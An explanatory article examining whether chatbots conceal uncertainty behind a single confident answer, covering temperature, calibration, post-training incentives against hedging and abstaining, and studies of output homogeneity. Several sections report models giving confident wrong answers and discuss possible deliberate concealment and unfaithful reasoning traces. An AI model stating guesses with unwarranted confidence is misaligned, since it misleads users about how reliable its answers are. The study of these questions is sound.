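# Do Chatbots Hide Their Uncertainty Behind a Single Answer?

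## What the complaint says and the terms needed to test it

A chatbot is a service, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, that answers typed or spoken questions. It normally gives one answer in fluent, confident-sounding prose. Critics object that a single answer hides the possibility that the same chatbot would have answered differently a minute later, or that informed people disagree about the matter.

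The complaint is older than chatbots. *The dilemma of the direct answer* (2021) raised it about web search engines, which first listed sources that matched a query, then recommended a single source, and finally showed an answer taken from it. Users seemed to like the change, but it had drawbacks for them and for developers. An early KMWorld column about chatbots, *The ChatGPT ways of knowledge*, argued that links on the early web reminded readers that people argue about nearly everything, whereas a chatbot delivers the majority view as if from a "Big Book of All Knowledge". Researchers quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) said that clinicians keep several diagnoses open and refine them, while language models "collapse prematurely into single answers". According to the University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), all 27 models in one study gave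 more uniform information than a Google search.

These are different complaints. Settling on a diagnosis too early is a failure to handle one's own uncertainty, but a model with no uncertainty could still pass on too little of what people know.

### From word probabilities to one answer

Each chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that predicts text. Given a question and the answer so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete. A model trained only to predict text is called a base model. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, which changes the probabilities through further training on human preferences or scored tasks.

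Temperature is the setting that controls the draw. At a temperature of 1, the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower settings increase the probability of the most likely token, and higher ones make the probabilities more even. Suppose a question has three possible answers, each one token long, with probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 those become roughly 78, 20 and 2 percent, and at temperature 2 they become roughly 47, 33 and 19 percent. At zero the software always takes the most likely token, so the leading answer comes up practically every time, although the model's own probabilities have not changed. A report that a chatbot "always says the same thing" should therefore include the temperature.

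A model's answer distribution is the set of answers it could give to one question, with the probability of each. Differences in phrasing do not count, so "1961" and "August 4, 1961" are the same answer to "When was Barack Obama born?" Output diversity is how much the answers differ in meaning. *Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models* (2025), the study behind the Copenhagen announcement, measures it by how much the answers' claims about the world vary.

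The user normally sees one answer sampled from the model's distribution over possible answers. *Self-reflective Uncertainties* (Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a model asked for the main city of France. The model's distribution puts 75 percent on Paris and the rest on cities such as Toulouse and Marseille. The ordinary output is a plain sentence about Paris, but a fuller answer would also give the 75 percent and name the other candidates.

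### Two questions, 100 times each

Suppose someone asks a chatbot Question 1 in 100 separate conversations and gets A 60 times, B 30 times and C 10 times. An ordinary user asks once and most likely sees "A", with nothing in the wording to show that the chatbot gives a different answer 40% of the time. This is undisclosed variation. Undisclosed narrowness is when the chatbot answers A to Question 2 all 100 times without indicating that experts on the subject split evenly between A and B.

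The two cases look identical in a single exchange. Asking again will expose variation if the temperature is above zero, but exposing narrowness takes an outside record of what experts or sources hold. An opinion article in Communications of the ACM reports that ChatGPT, when asked a question about quantum physics, assumed the Copenhagen interpretation, on which measuring a particle collapses its wavefunction, and left out the many-worlds interpretation, on which measurement splits reality into branches. The two interpretations make the same predictions, so experiment does not favor either. This looks like a real Question 2, but without more runs nobody can tell whether many-worlds would have appeared in 30 of the next 100 answers.

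A narrow distribution is not always a fault. Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content* (2026) points out that users who ask who won the 2024 Super Bowl want the same correct answer every time. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that fewer suggestions may be better than many when a reader asks for a book and specifies the language, genre and purpose. The same paper distinguishes the diversity a user can readily reach from the diversity latent in the model. A chatbot that gives A 100 times may produce B when asked what the other camp thinks, but a user who has never heard of the other camp has no reason to ask.

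It also matters which answer one takes as the standard. The most probable answer is the one a model gives most often, and the most accepted answer is the one most people would give. Neither need be correct. Asked what makes a shape a fractal, most people would say that it repeats itself at every scale. Benoit Mandelbrot, who coined the word, defined it more strictly, requiring the shape's Hausdorff dimension, a measure of how thoroughly it fills space, to exceed its topological dimension, which is 1 for any curve however crinkled. A model might most often reply that a fractal has a dimension that is not a whole number. These three answers classify shapes differently. A straight line consists of smaller copies of itself, so it is a fractal by the popular definition but not by Mandelbrot's. The model's rule would exclude the boundary of the Mandelbrot set, one of the most famous fractals, because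 its Hausdorff dimension is exactly 2.

The Communications of the ACM article reports that ChatGPT began with self-similarity and moved toward Mandelbrot's definition only as the conversation went on. It attributes this to a model learning from the majority of examples, when rigorous statements are a minority of what people write. But the view found in most texts may not be the view of most people or most experts.

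### Four claims in one complaint

The complaint combines four claims, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for the rest.

1. The answers are narrow. A model's answers to a question cover less ground than informed people or good sources do. Testing this takes many samples from the model and a comparison group outside it.
2. The model has a usable signal of its own uncertainty. Its probabilities, its internal activity or the spread of its repeated answers differ between questions it handles reliably and questions it does not.
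3. The wording conveys neither. Answers sound about as sure when the model wavers, or when experts disagree, as when the matter is settled.
4. Readers are misled. They come away thinking an answer firmer, or more widely shared, than it is. Only experiments with readers can show this, since a reader who treats every chatbot answer as one stranger's opinion may lose little from a missing "probably".

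Narrow answers and a usable signal are partly in tension. Resampling Question 1 produces a signal, the 60, 30 and 10 split, because the answers vary. The answers to Question 2 are always the same, so resampling gives no warning. A signal might still exist elsewhere in the model, but finding it would take other methods.

### Sounding sure, being consistent and being right

A hedge is a word or phrase that signals doubt, such as "probably" or "I think". Decisiveness is how confident an answer sounds. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) defines it as the probability, from 0 to 1, that a reader would give to a claim based only on its wording. The scale is imprecise because people differ over what hedges mean. In studies reviewed in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), the word "possible"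 covered probabilities from 17 to 89 percent, with an average of 42 percent.

Intrinsic confidence measures the model's consistency as the share of resampled answers that do not contradict the answer given. In their 2024 experiments, Yona and colleagues drew 20 further answers to each question and had another language model check each one for contradiction. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) adopts the same idea. Contradiction is the right test because answers can differ without conflicting. "Honolulu" and "Hawaii" are both fair answers to where Obama was born, and a model that alternates between them is not contradicting itself. In Question 1, answer A has an intrinsic confidence of 60 percent. One user in ten gets C, which has an intrinsic confidence of 10 percent but is quite possibly worded with the same certainty.

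Faithful uncertainty is a match between decisiveness and intrinsic confidence. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives it a practical reading, in which "I am confident" should mean that the model would likely give the same answer again, and "I am uncertain" that it might well give a conflicting one. A bare "A" in reply to Question 1 fails this standard, while "probably A, though it could be B" comes close to meeting it. In reply to Question 2, however, a bare "A" passes because the model would give the same answer again. Faithful uncertainty therefore addresses undisclosed variation but not undisclosed narrowness.

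Stated confidence is calibrated if it matches the share of answers that are correct, so that about 80 of every 100 answers given with 80 percent confidence are right. Discrimination is how well confidence scores separate correct answers from wrong ones. A model can be perfectly calibrated and still have no discrimination. Yona and colleagues give the example of a model that attaches a confidence of 0.6 to every answer and is right 60 percent of the time, so its scores don't help anyone decide which answers to check. Calibration also describes a whole batch of answers, whereas faithful uncertainty applies to each answer separately.

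The 2024 paper compares calibration and faithfulness as goals for a chatbot, using a thought experiment about a model that learned from conspiracy channels and now repeats a falsehood with complete consistency. A calibrated model would hedge the falsehood, while a faithful one would state it flatly. Yona and colleagues prefer faithfulness, partly because a hedge here would misrepresent the model's own state and partly because faithfulness is more feasible. It needs only information inside the model. Useful calibration requires telling true answers from false ones, and a model that can't do that can only hedge everything alike. This is a good argument about what developers can reasonably build, but it offers less to someone who reads the falsehood hoping to learn about the world, because the flat statement reflects only the model's confidence.

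### Where the uncertainty comes from

A split like the one in Question 1 can have several causes, which call for different replies. *A Taxonomy for Understanding and Identifying Uncertainty in AI-Generated Responses* (Prabhudesai, Goldstein and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three. First, the question may be ambiguous. A car's fuel economy depends on whether the driver means city or highway driving, so the chatbot should ask or give both figures. Second, knowledge may be missing, as when someone asks a model with training data up to 2023 about a 2024 car. The honest reply is to admit this or give a rough estimate labeled as one. Third, the world itself may vary. The driving time from the southern tip of Manhattan to Columbus Circle changes from trip to trip, and more study won't reduce it to a single number, so a range of 20 to 45 minutes is a better answer than 20.

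Contested values are a fourth source. Two people can agree on every fact about assisted dying and still disagree about whether the law should allow it. Neither more data nor a clearer question would resolve their disagreement, so a fair answer sets out the positions. (Yona and colleagues (2026) also list a "normative" source, but they mean doubt about how the model ought to behave.) Real questions often involve more than one source. For example, KMWorld notes that French and English Wikipedia disagree about who invented the airplane. That disagreement could come from national pride or from the lack of an agreed test for what counts as a first flight.

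Specialists call uncertainty from missing knowledge "epistemic" and uncertainty from randomness "aleatory", but usage varies, and the 2024 paper on faithful uncertainty swaps the two labels. The plain names "missing knowledge" and "randomness" are therefore less likely to be misread.

Prabhudesai and colleagues tested whether the distribution of a model's answers can reveal the source of its uncertainty. They asked GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old, about cars and delivery times. They sampled 25 answers at a raised temperature, and separately recorded the probabilities of the five most likely tokens. Ambiguous questions, such as one about cargo space that didn't specify whether the rear seats were up or down, often produced two peaks. A question about a fictional vehicle produced a low, flat spread, delivery times produced something like a bell curve, and a well-documented fact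 produced one sharp peak. The probability of the chosen token alone did not distinguish the sources. Asking for 25 guesses in one reply also worked poorly, and sometimes produced a fairly even spread for facts that were not in doubt. The experiment used only four question templates, all with numerical answers, so it shows little more than that such a diagnosis is possible. No template covered contested values, on which a model may well give one steady answer, as in Question 2.

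### What "hide" could mean

In the weakest sense of the word, a chatbot hides something when its answer leaves out relevant information that the system could have included, whatever the reason. Yona and colleagues have this sense in mind when they argue that a model with two equally likely and contradictory answers should not state one decisively and drop the other. Testing for this kind of hiding requires only comparing the answer's wording with a set of resampled answers or a survey of experts.

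A second reading is that the model has no access to its own state, so its answers vary but it cannot report that they do. To test this, a researcher asks the model to describe its range of answers and checks the description against real samples. Kirchhof and colleagues built a measure for this. They blank out a word in a fresh answer and have a second model guess it twice, once using the first model's summary and once using 50 sampled answers. If the summary captures the distribution, the two guesses should agree. Even reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, did badly at describing their own distributions. The summaries were good when the researchers sampled many answers first and then had a model summarize them. The information was therefore available to the system as a whole, but a model answering in one pass could not put it into words, so "hide" is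 a poor description of what it does.

Deliberate concealment is the strongest charge. Proving it requires evidence that the model represents its uncertainty, that its wording departs from what it represents, and that the departure serves some end. Ulmer and colleagues observe that people sometimes overstate their confidence to persuade, and that chatbots' confident errors resemble this tactic, but users see only the response, not any intent behind it. Reasoning traces, the working that some models write out before the final answer, offer a partial view. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) collects them alongside the final responses to compare internal with expressed behavior. A trace that expresses doubt before an unhedged answer would be much stronger evidence than resampling. But a trace is also text the model generates, and it may not accurately record how the model reached its answer.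 Hedges call for the same caution. Yona and colleagues warn that a model may learn to hedge whenever a question mentions something obscure, without drawing on its own internal state.

Companies can also hide a chatbot's uncertainty. Most chatbots show only text, although the software behind them computes a probability for every token. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) calls this a design choice rather than a technical necessity, since some programming interfaces do export the probabilities, and describes the industry as moving toward showing less. Sampling a chatbot's answers can't reveal whether a company leaves the probabilities out to keep the page simple, to protect its technology or to make the answers look more certain than they are, so finding out would require the company's own records.

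## Theory: why training rewards one confident answer

Pretraining, the stage that produces a base model, does not favor a single answer. Suppose a question appears many times in the training text, and the reply is A half the time, B 30 percent of the time and C 20 percent. Pretraining scores the model on the logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that came next, so the best possible score comes from giving A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A model that put everything on A would receive an infinite penalty the first time the reply was B. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that a weak form of calibration follows from this scoring. It also reprints a chart showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning.

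The pressure toward one confident answer must therefore come mostly from post-training. Researchers have described four mechanisms that could produce it.

### A reward for one correct answer

In reinforcement learning, the model produces an answer, a program or another model scores it, and training then makes high-scoring answers more probable. For mathematics, code and other checkable tasks, the score is usually 1 if the answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) argue that this scoring suits tests with one right answer but does not suit much of real life. Their example is a patient with a fever and pain in the lower right abdomen, who may have appendicitis or a kidney stone.

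Suppose that among patients whose records look the same to the model, half have condition A, 30 percent have B and 20 percent have C. A model that always answers A gets an average reward of 0.5. A model that gives each answer as often as the condition occurs gets 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.38. No mixture of answers can average more than 0.5, because its average reward is a weighted average of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

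Training shifts probability to A gradually. On average, an update favors answers with rewards above the model's current average and works against those below it. When the average is 0.38, A is above it and B and C are below. As A becomes more common, the average climbs toward 0.5, and B and C fall further below it. Even if A had only a small lead, with chances of 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, all the probability would end up on A, only more slowly.

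This helps someone who wants a single diagnosis, since the model is now right 50 times in 100 instead of 38. But resampling no longer reveals any doubt. Before training, the model's intrinsic confidence in A was 50 percent, which was also A's chance of being right. Afterward it is 100 percent, so a bare "A" passes the test of faithful uncertainty even though A is still right only half the time. If a good clinician would have kept B and C in mind, the model's answers are now too narrow, and the user is not told this, just as they were not told that the answers varied before training.

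The argument assumes that the model cannot tell these patients apart and that the grader accepts only one answer per case. If some detail in the record separated the patients, training would reward the model for using it. Where several answers are correct, as when different programs pass the same tests, every mixture of them earns a reward of 1, so the reward favors neither variety nor repetition. Puri and colleagues describe loss of variety as a common failure of models trained on 0-or-1 rewards, but the reward alone cannot explain that loss in cases like these. The argument also does not apply to questions without an answer key, such as whether the law should allow assisted dying. It does not explain tone either, because "A" and "probably A" earn the same reward if the grader reads only the final answer.

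### Preference training and the pull of familiar text

For open-ended questions, developers mostly rely on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict which answer they would prefer and expresses this as a number. Developers then train the chatbot's model to produce answers with high rewards, minus a penalty for moving away from the base model. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best possible result has an exact form:

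new probability = base probability × exp(reward / β) ÷ Z

Here exp is the exponential function, and Z is the total that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. If every answer has the same reward, the exponential factor cancels and the base model's distribution doesn't change.

The penalty limits the first mechanism. Suppose A, B and C have chances of being right of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and these numbers are both their rewards and their base probabilities. With β at 1, the trained model gives A, B and C 56, 27 and 17 percent of the time. With β at 0.1, it gives them 91, 7 and 2 percent of the time. The probability of A approaches 100 percent only as β approaches zero.

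The same formula can make a model almost always give an answer that only a modest majority of raters prefer. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that found such an effect. Suppose the base model is evenly split between A and B, and 60 percent of raters prefer A. The Bradley–Terry model, the standard model of such comparisons, sets the difference between the two rewards at the logarithm of 1.5 (60/40). Training then multiplies the odds of A by 1.5 raised to the power 1/β. The trained model answers A 60 percent of the time if β is 1, matching the raters, and 98 percent of the time if β is 0.1.

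Zhang and colleagues add a cause that lies in the raters' taste. Psychologists have long found that people like familiar text and more readily believe text that is easy to process. If so, raters will tend to prefer the more typical of two equally good answers. The paper measures typicality by the logarithm of the probability that the base model gives an answer, and writes the reward, apart from a noise term, as

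reward = true quality + α × log(base probability)

where α is the strength of the bias. Put this into the formula for the optimum, and exp(α × log(base probability) / β) becomes the base probability raised to the power α/β. The base probability was already there once, so the powers add:

new probability ∝ (base probability)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality / β)

Among answers of equal quality, only the first factor matters. A positive α makes the power larger than 1, which raises the probability of common answers and lowers that of rare ones. If α is twice β, the power is 3. Starting probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 have cubes of 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, which add up to 0.16, so the new probabilities are about 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. Sampling whole answers at a temperature of one third would have the same effect, but here the change is in the model itself and remains when the software samples at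 a temperature of 1.

Zhang and colleagues tested raters for this bias using HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for each response's correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the response that a base model assigned a higher probability tended to be rated more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a standard error of 0.07. A response one standard deviation more typical than the other in its pair had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of being rated more helpful. In four other datasets, base models gave the preferred response the higher probability 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance.

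This is good evidence that raters score typical text higher, but weaker evidence that they reward typicality itself. Two equally correct responses may differ in clarity, and clear writing may also be more probable. The four further datasets mostly had no separate correctness ratings to match on, and in one of them GPT-4 did the rating. The estimates of α also don't give the size of the power, because the derivation uses the log-probability of a whole answer, whereas the regression uses the average per token. The two are the same for a one-token answer, but for a 200-token answer, a weight of 0.57 on the average equals a weight of about 0.003 on the total. The power of 3 is therefore an illustration and can't be inferred from the HelpSteer result.

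The typicality argument works best where many answers are about equally good, as with jokes or stories. It may also hold for contested questions, if raters are equally happy with a competent statement of either side. Training would then make the side the base model already favors even more likely. But typicality alone never changes which of two equally good answers is more likely, and it leaves an even split even, since two equal probabilities stay equal when cubed. A model that always gives one side of an evenly divided debate must have leaned that way before preference training, or have learned from raters who favored that side.

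Other parts of post-training don't necessarily narrow a model's answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) examined supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and found that it has no inherent bias toward narrow answers and could also make them too diverse, depending on the model and the dataset. On preference training, though, the paper agrees with Zhang and colleagues that a perfect reward model would not help, because it would reproduce the raters' taste exactly. Collecting more preferences of the same kind wouldn't help either.

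### When "I don't know" scores zero

Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. This is a clear example of undisclosed variation, which the paper argues persists because of how developers grade their models.

Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". An answer with probability p of being right scores p on average, and abstaining scores 0. Any guess that might be right therefore scores better on average than abstaining, even a random date with 1 chance in 365. If a wrong answer instead loses L points, a guess scores p − L(1 − p) on average, which is better than abstaining only when p is greater than L/(1 + L).

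| Penalty for a wrong answer | Guessing pays if the chance of being right is above | Average score for answering A, which is right half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.5 |
| 1 | 50% | 0 |
| 3 | 75% | −1 |
| 9 | 90% | −4 |

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular tests in 2025 and found that nine gave no credit for answering "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but its rubric might still rank that answer below a fair one containing fabrications.

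A follow-up paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), tests a simple remedy for undisclosed variation, in which the model answers each question twice and abstains if its answers conflict. On 4,326 short factual questions, the remedy reduced wrong answers for all four frontier models of the time that were tested. It also reduced their accuracy, so a developer who watches only accuracy would reject it. The remedy lowered GPT-5's score from 0.49 to 0.42 when wrong answers carried no penalty, but raised it from 0.05 to 0.28 when each wrong answer lost a point.

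This argument about tests applies to training only if developers choose data, methods and finished models by their test scores. The link is more direct when the training reward follows the same rule. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) uses a training reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a deduction for an error. Setting the deduction to zero gives the usual training, which produces a model that always answers. The paper suggests a deduction of 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis, where a model should then answer only if it is more than 99 percent likely to be right. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), changing the reward for "I don't know" shifted the balance between accuracy and wrong answers, as the theory predicts. Moderate rewards cut wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly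 in larger models.

But better grading may not be enough. Yona and colleagues (2026) argue that models cannot tell their right answers from their wrong ones well enough to abstain without withholding many correct answers. They simulated a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25 percent of the time and distinguishes right from wrong answers about as well as is typical in published results. To bring its errors down to 5 percent, it had to withhold 52 percent of its correct answers. Developers who want a useful product may therefore prefer guessing, whatever the leaderboards reward. The two accounts are compatible, but they lead to different advice. Kalai and colleagues want tests to state a penalty for errors, while Yona and colleagues want models to answer and hedge.

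The grading argument concerns only the choice between answering and abstaining. It doesn't explain why a model that guesses leaves out "I think", since a grader checking for the right date can find it in a hedged sentence too. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge in the 2026 paper that their three categories (correct, incorrect and abstaining) leave out phrases such as "I would guess". The argument also doesn't require a model to make the same guess each time, so it is consistent with DeepSeek-V3 giving three different birthdays.

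### Raters and reward models that mark down hedges

Reward models are a more direct explanation for the missing "I think". In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on questions with known answers. They worded each answer once plainly and once after the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". A good reward model should rank a plain correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, then a hedged wrong one, and a plain wrong one last. On average, the models' accuracy in picking the correct answer fell by 22.6 percentage points when that answer was hedged. The drop ranged from 9.4 points, for the oldest model, to 30.6.

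One of the five, from the Skywork family, led a public ranking of reward models at the time. On school mathematics problems, it scored a hedged correct answer above a plain wrong one in only 26.5 percent of cases. When both answers were wrong, it scored the hedged one higher 0.7 percent of the time. Its bias toward plain wording also had little to do with whether it could identify the correct answer. Even on questions where it ranked the answers wrongly, it scored the plain version of the correct answer above the hedged one in 87 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the dataset.

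Fein and colleagues then found the direction in each reward model's internal activity that separates hedged from plain wording, and removed it. This nearly eliminated the penalty for hedging, while average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1 percent. Reward models therefore don't need the penalty to judge quality. The study used only one hedging phrase and questions with checkable answers. It also did not train any chatbot on these reward models, so it shows that the incentive exists but not how it affects chatbots.

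*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews the evidence and traces the penalty on hedging to the people who supply the preferences. They rate expressions of uncertainty lower and are less likely to notice factual errors in assertive text. A rater who misses an error rewards the answer as though it were correct, which would favor assertive wording even if raters didn't mind hedging.

Older measurements support this. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) attached different confidence scores to the same response and found that reward models consistently favored the higher score, whether the response was good or bad. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), a reward model scored plain statements such as "It is A" highest, at an average of 4.03, compared with 0.82 for statements with a strengthening phrase, such as "I am certain that it is A", and −1.86 for statements with a hedge. The human raters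 whose judgments are used to train such models were biased against hedges but did not favor strengthening phrases.

This mechanism leaves some facts unexplained. After preference training, the models in the 2024 study used more strengthening phrases than hedges, although plain statements received more reward than either. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that training on long reasoning instead produces expressions of doubt and changes of course that other models rarely show.

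### Narrow answers and flat wording can occur apart

Penalizing hedges can leave the spread of a model's answers unchanged. Suppose a base model gives A, B and C with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and hedges half of its replies, whichever answer it gives. Suppose also that 60 percent of raters prefer the plain version of any answer, and that β is 0.1. By the earlier arithmetic, the trained model hedges about 2 percent of the time. The penalty applies equally to all three answers, so their probabilities remain 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Similarly, grading that gives no credit for "I don't know" removes that reply but doesn't determine how probability is spread among the rest.

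Actual wording is slightly more informative than in this example. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3 percent of wrong answers carried no hedge and only 2.1 percent were assertive, which is consistent with a reward for plain statements. But the models hedged wrong answers more often than right ones (24.7 versus 11.1 percent), so some signal of uncertainty had survived training. This signal was of limited use to a reader because 40.2 percent of the unhedged answers were also wrong.

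Narrowing can also occur without overconfident wording. Puri and colleagues describe a training reward that requires the model to state its confidence in each answer. The model gets 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the square of the difference between that score and its stated confidence. If an answer has probability p of being right, the model does best by stating p, and its average reward is p squared. Always answering A with 50 percent confidence therefore earns 0.25 on average, while giving each answer in proportion to its probability, with accurate confidence each time, earns 0.16. Training on this reward still pushes all the probability onto A, but the model now adds that it is 50 percent sure. The user learns that A is as likely to be wrong as right, but does not hear about B or C unless training also rewards the model for naming them, as in the multi-answer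 training that Puri and colleagues propose.

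## Repeated sampling: how alike a model's answers are

If post-training narrows a model's answers, asking the same question many times should show this. People who build products on language models already repeat prompts by hand. One participant in *Beyond One Output* (2026), a study of how such people work, had recruited her husband and a graduate student to run prompts hundreds of times in ChatGPT, looking for rare replies.

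### Turning answers into numbers

Reading thousands of answers is slow, so researchers usually compare them with an embedding model, a program that converts a text into a long list of numbers called a vector. Texts with similar content get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual score is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and near 0 when the texts are unrelated. Fifty answers to one question form 1,225 pairs, and researchers average the score over all the pairs.

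Very different sets of answers can have the same average similarity. Suppose a pair of answers scores 0.9 if both give the same idea and 0.7 if they give different ideas. A model that divides its answers evenly between two ideas will average about 0.8. So will a model that gives one idea 71 percent of the time and a new idea each remaining time. A model that always gives the same idea could also average 0.8 if its wording varied enough.

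The alternative is to sort the answers into groups and count the groups. In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) count two answers as different only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. A story with the same plot and new character names therefore doesn't count as different. They labeled 1,100 pairs of answers by this rule and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. It agreed with the human labels on 79 of the remaining 100.

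Counts also depend on the number of samples. An answer with a 1 percent chance of appearing each time has a 61 percent chance of not appearing in 50 samples. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) sampled 1,000 answers from each model to each of two open-ended prompts, and estimated that for most of the models these included only about 23 percent of the distinct answers the model could give. But it treated two answers as equivalent if their vectors were closer than the median distance, and a different cutoff would change the count.

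### The "Artificial Hivemind"

The best-known study of this kind is *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). It won a Best Paper Award at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, according to the University of Washington's computer science school, the Allen School (2026).

Jiang and colleagues drew on WildChat, a public collection of a million real conversations with ChatGPT. They kept short English queries and used GPT-4o to help find about 26,000 with many reasonable answers and no single correct one. For 100 of these queries, they collected 50 answers each from more than 70 models. In 79 percent of cases, a model's answers to the same query had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were almost as alike, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82.

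Another test pooled 1,250 answers per query from 25 models and picked out the 50 most similar to one another. On average, those 50 came from about eight models. They would all have come from a single model if every model had its own distinctive answer. According to The Hechinger Report, when Jiang asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a 50-word story about a colorful toad, the model kept naming the toad Ziggy or Pip, even at a high temperature.

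The study also collected 31,250 human judgments of the answers, with 25 people judging each item. The judges often disagreed about which of two answers was better. Reward models' scores correlated less with the average human rating when answers were similar in quality or when the judges disagreed about them. Jiang and colleagues argue that a reward model that scores equally good answers differently will cause a chatbot to favor one of them. This would be another cause of narrow answers, besides the raters' preference for familiar text. However, some of the drop in correlation is statistical. When answers have nearly equal ratings, chance disagreement among raters accounts for more of the difference between them, so the correlation would fall even if the reward model was no worse at judging them.

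### How high is 0.8?

As a baseline, the original paper used pairs of answers to different queries, which typically score between 0.1 and 0.2. One such pair consists of a blurb for an invented religion and an explanation of what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, consider this baseline too easy to exceed. Two answers to the same query share a topic, a vocabulary and often a format, so they will score much higher whether people or models wrote them.

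Schaeffer and colleagues instead looked at answers to the same query that express different ideas, such as one metaphor comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. Jiang's team gave them 43 models' answers to 50 queries. To separate the ideas, Schaeffer's team used an algorithm that grouped the answers by their vectors for all 50 queries. For 15 queries, they also had a language model (Claude Fable 5) label the main idea of 100 answers per query.

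| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.7 | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different queries | 0.11 | not given | 0.05% |
| Same query, different ideas (labeled by a language model) | 0.70 | 54% | 20% |
| Same query, different ideas (grouped by vectors) | 0.72 | 61% | 32% |
| Same query, all pairs in the original study | not given | 81% | 61% |

A pair that scores above 0.8 may therefore contain two distinct ideas. But pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 about two to three times as often as the different-idea pairs, so the new comparison reduces the effect but doesn't eliminate it. The figures in the last row come from a test with min-p, a sampling rule meant to increase variety. The original figures for ordinary sampling were at least as high.

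The different-idea pairs in the stricter comparison also come from models, so a writing style common to all models could raise their scores and make the remaining effect look too small. Style alone seems to matter little across topics, since two answers to different queries scored 0.111 when they came from the same model and 0.109 when they came from different models. It might matter more within a topic, but testing that would require human answers to the same queries. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some from paid online workers, but did not use the submissions because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

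The count of eight models has no baseline either. If the models' answers were interchangeable, 50 answers drawn from the pool would come from about 22 of the 25 models. Eight is closer to the count of one we would expect if each model had its own answer, but nobody has measured the count for 25 different writers.

Schaeffer and colleagues do not dispute the basic measurement. They repeated it with 15 models, including newer ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found an average similarity of 0.805 between answers from the same model. The newer models' answers were not noticeably more varied than those of older models.

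### Time is a river

The original paper's main example was a request for a metaphor about time. The paper reported that answers from 25 models "form just two primary clusters", one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues gave 15 models nearly the same request 50 times each and had Claude Fable 5 record what each of the 750 answers compared time to. Some answers contained several metaphors. A river appeared in 80.5 percent of answers, a sculptor in 18.4 percent, a pickpocket in 16.4 percent and a weaver in 13.6 percent, and many other comparisons were rarer. In 2,150 answers from the original team's models, a river appeared in 90.2 percent, a thief in 4.5 percent and weaving in only 3.3 percent.

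The critique rejects the description of two clusters but confirms that the answers are concentrated. On either account, someone who asks once will very probably get a river. Many of the rarer metaphors come from answers that list several. In the newer sample, 132 of the 750 answers did this, and most of them came from five models. Among the 617 answers that gave only one metaphor, 85.1 percent chose a river, and 26 of the 37 comparisons in the full sample never appeared. A user who receives a list can also see that there are alternatives.

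The example of time also favored the claim that a model's answers are alike. Schaeffer and colleagues chose 12 topics in advance, including love, food and the Internet, and answers about time varied the least within individual models.

The shape of the distribution affects how the answers might be made less alike. Jiang and colleagues found that min-p left most of the similarity in place and concluded that developers needed to change how they train models. Schaeffer and colleagues object that min-p has never been shown to increase diversity, so its failure is little evidence about other methods. Since rare metaphors already appear under an ordinary prompt, they tried five other wordings, one of which told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. Each wording spread the vectors out more in most comparisons.

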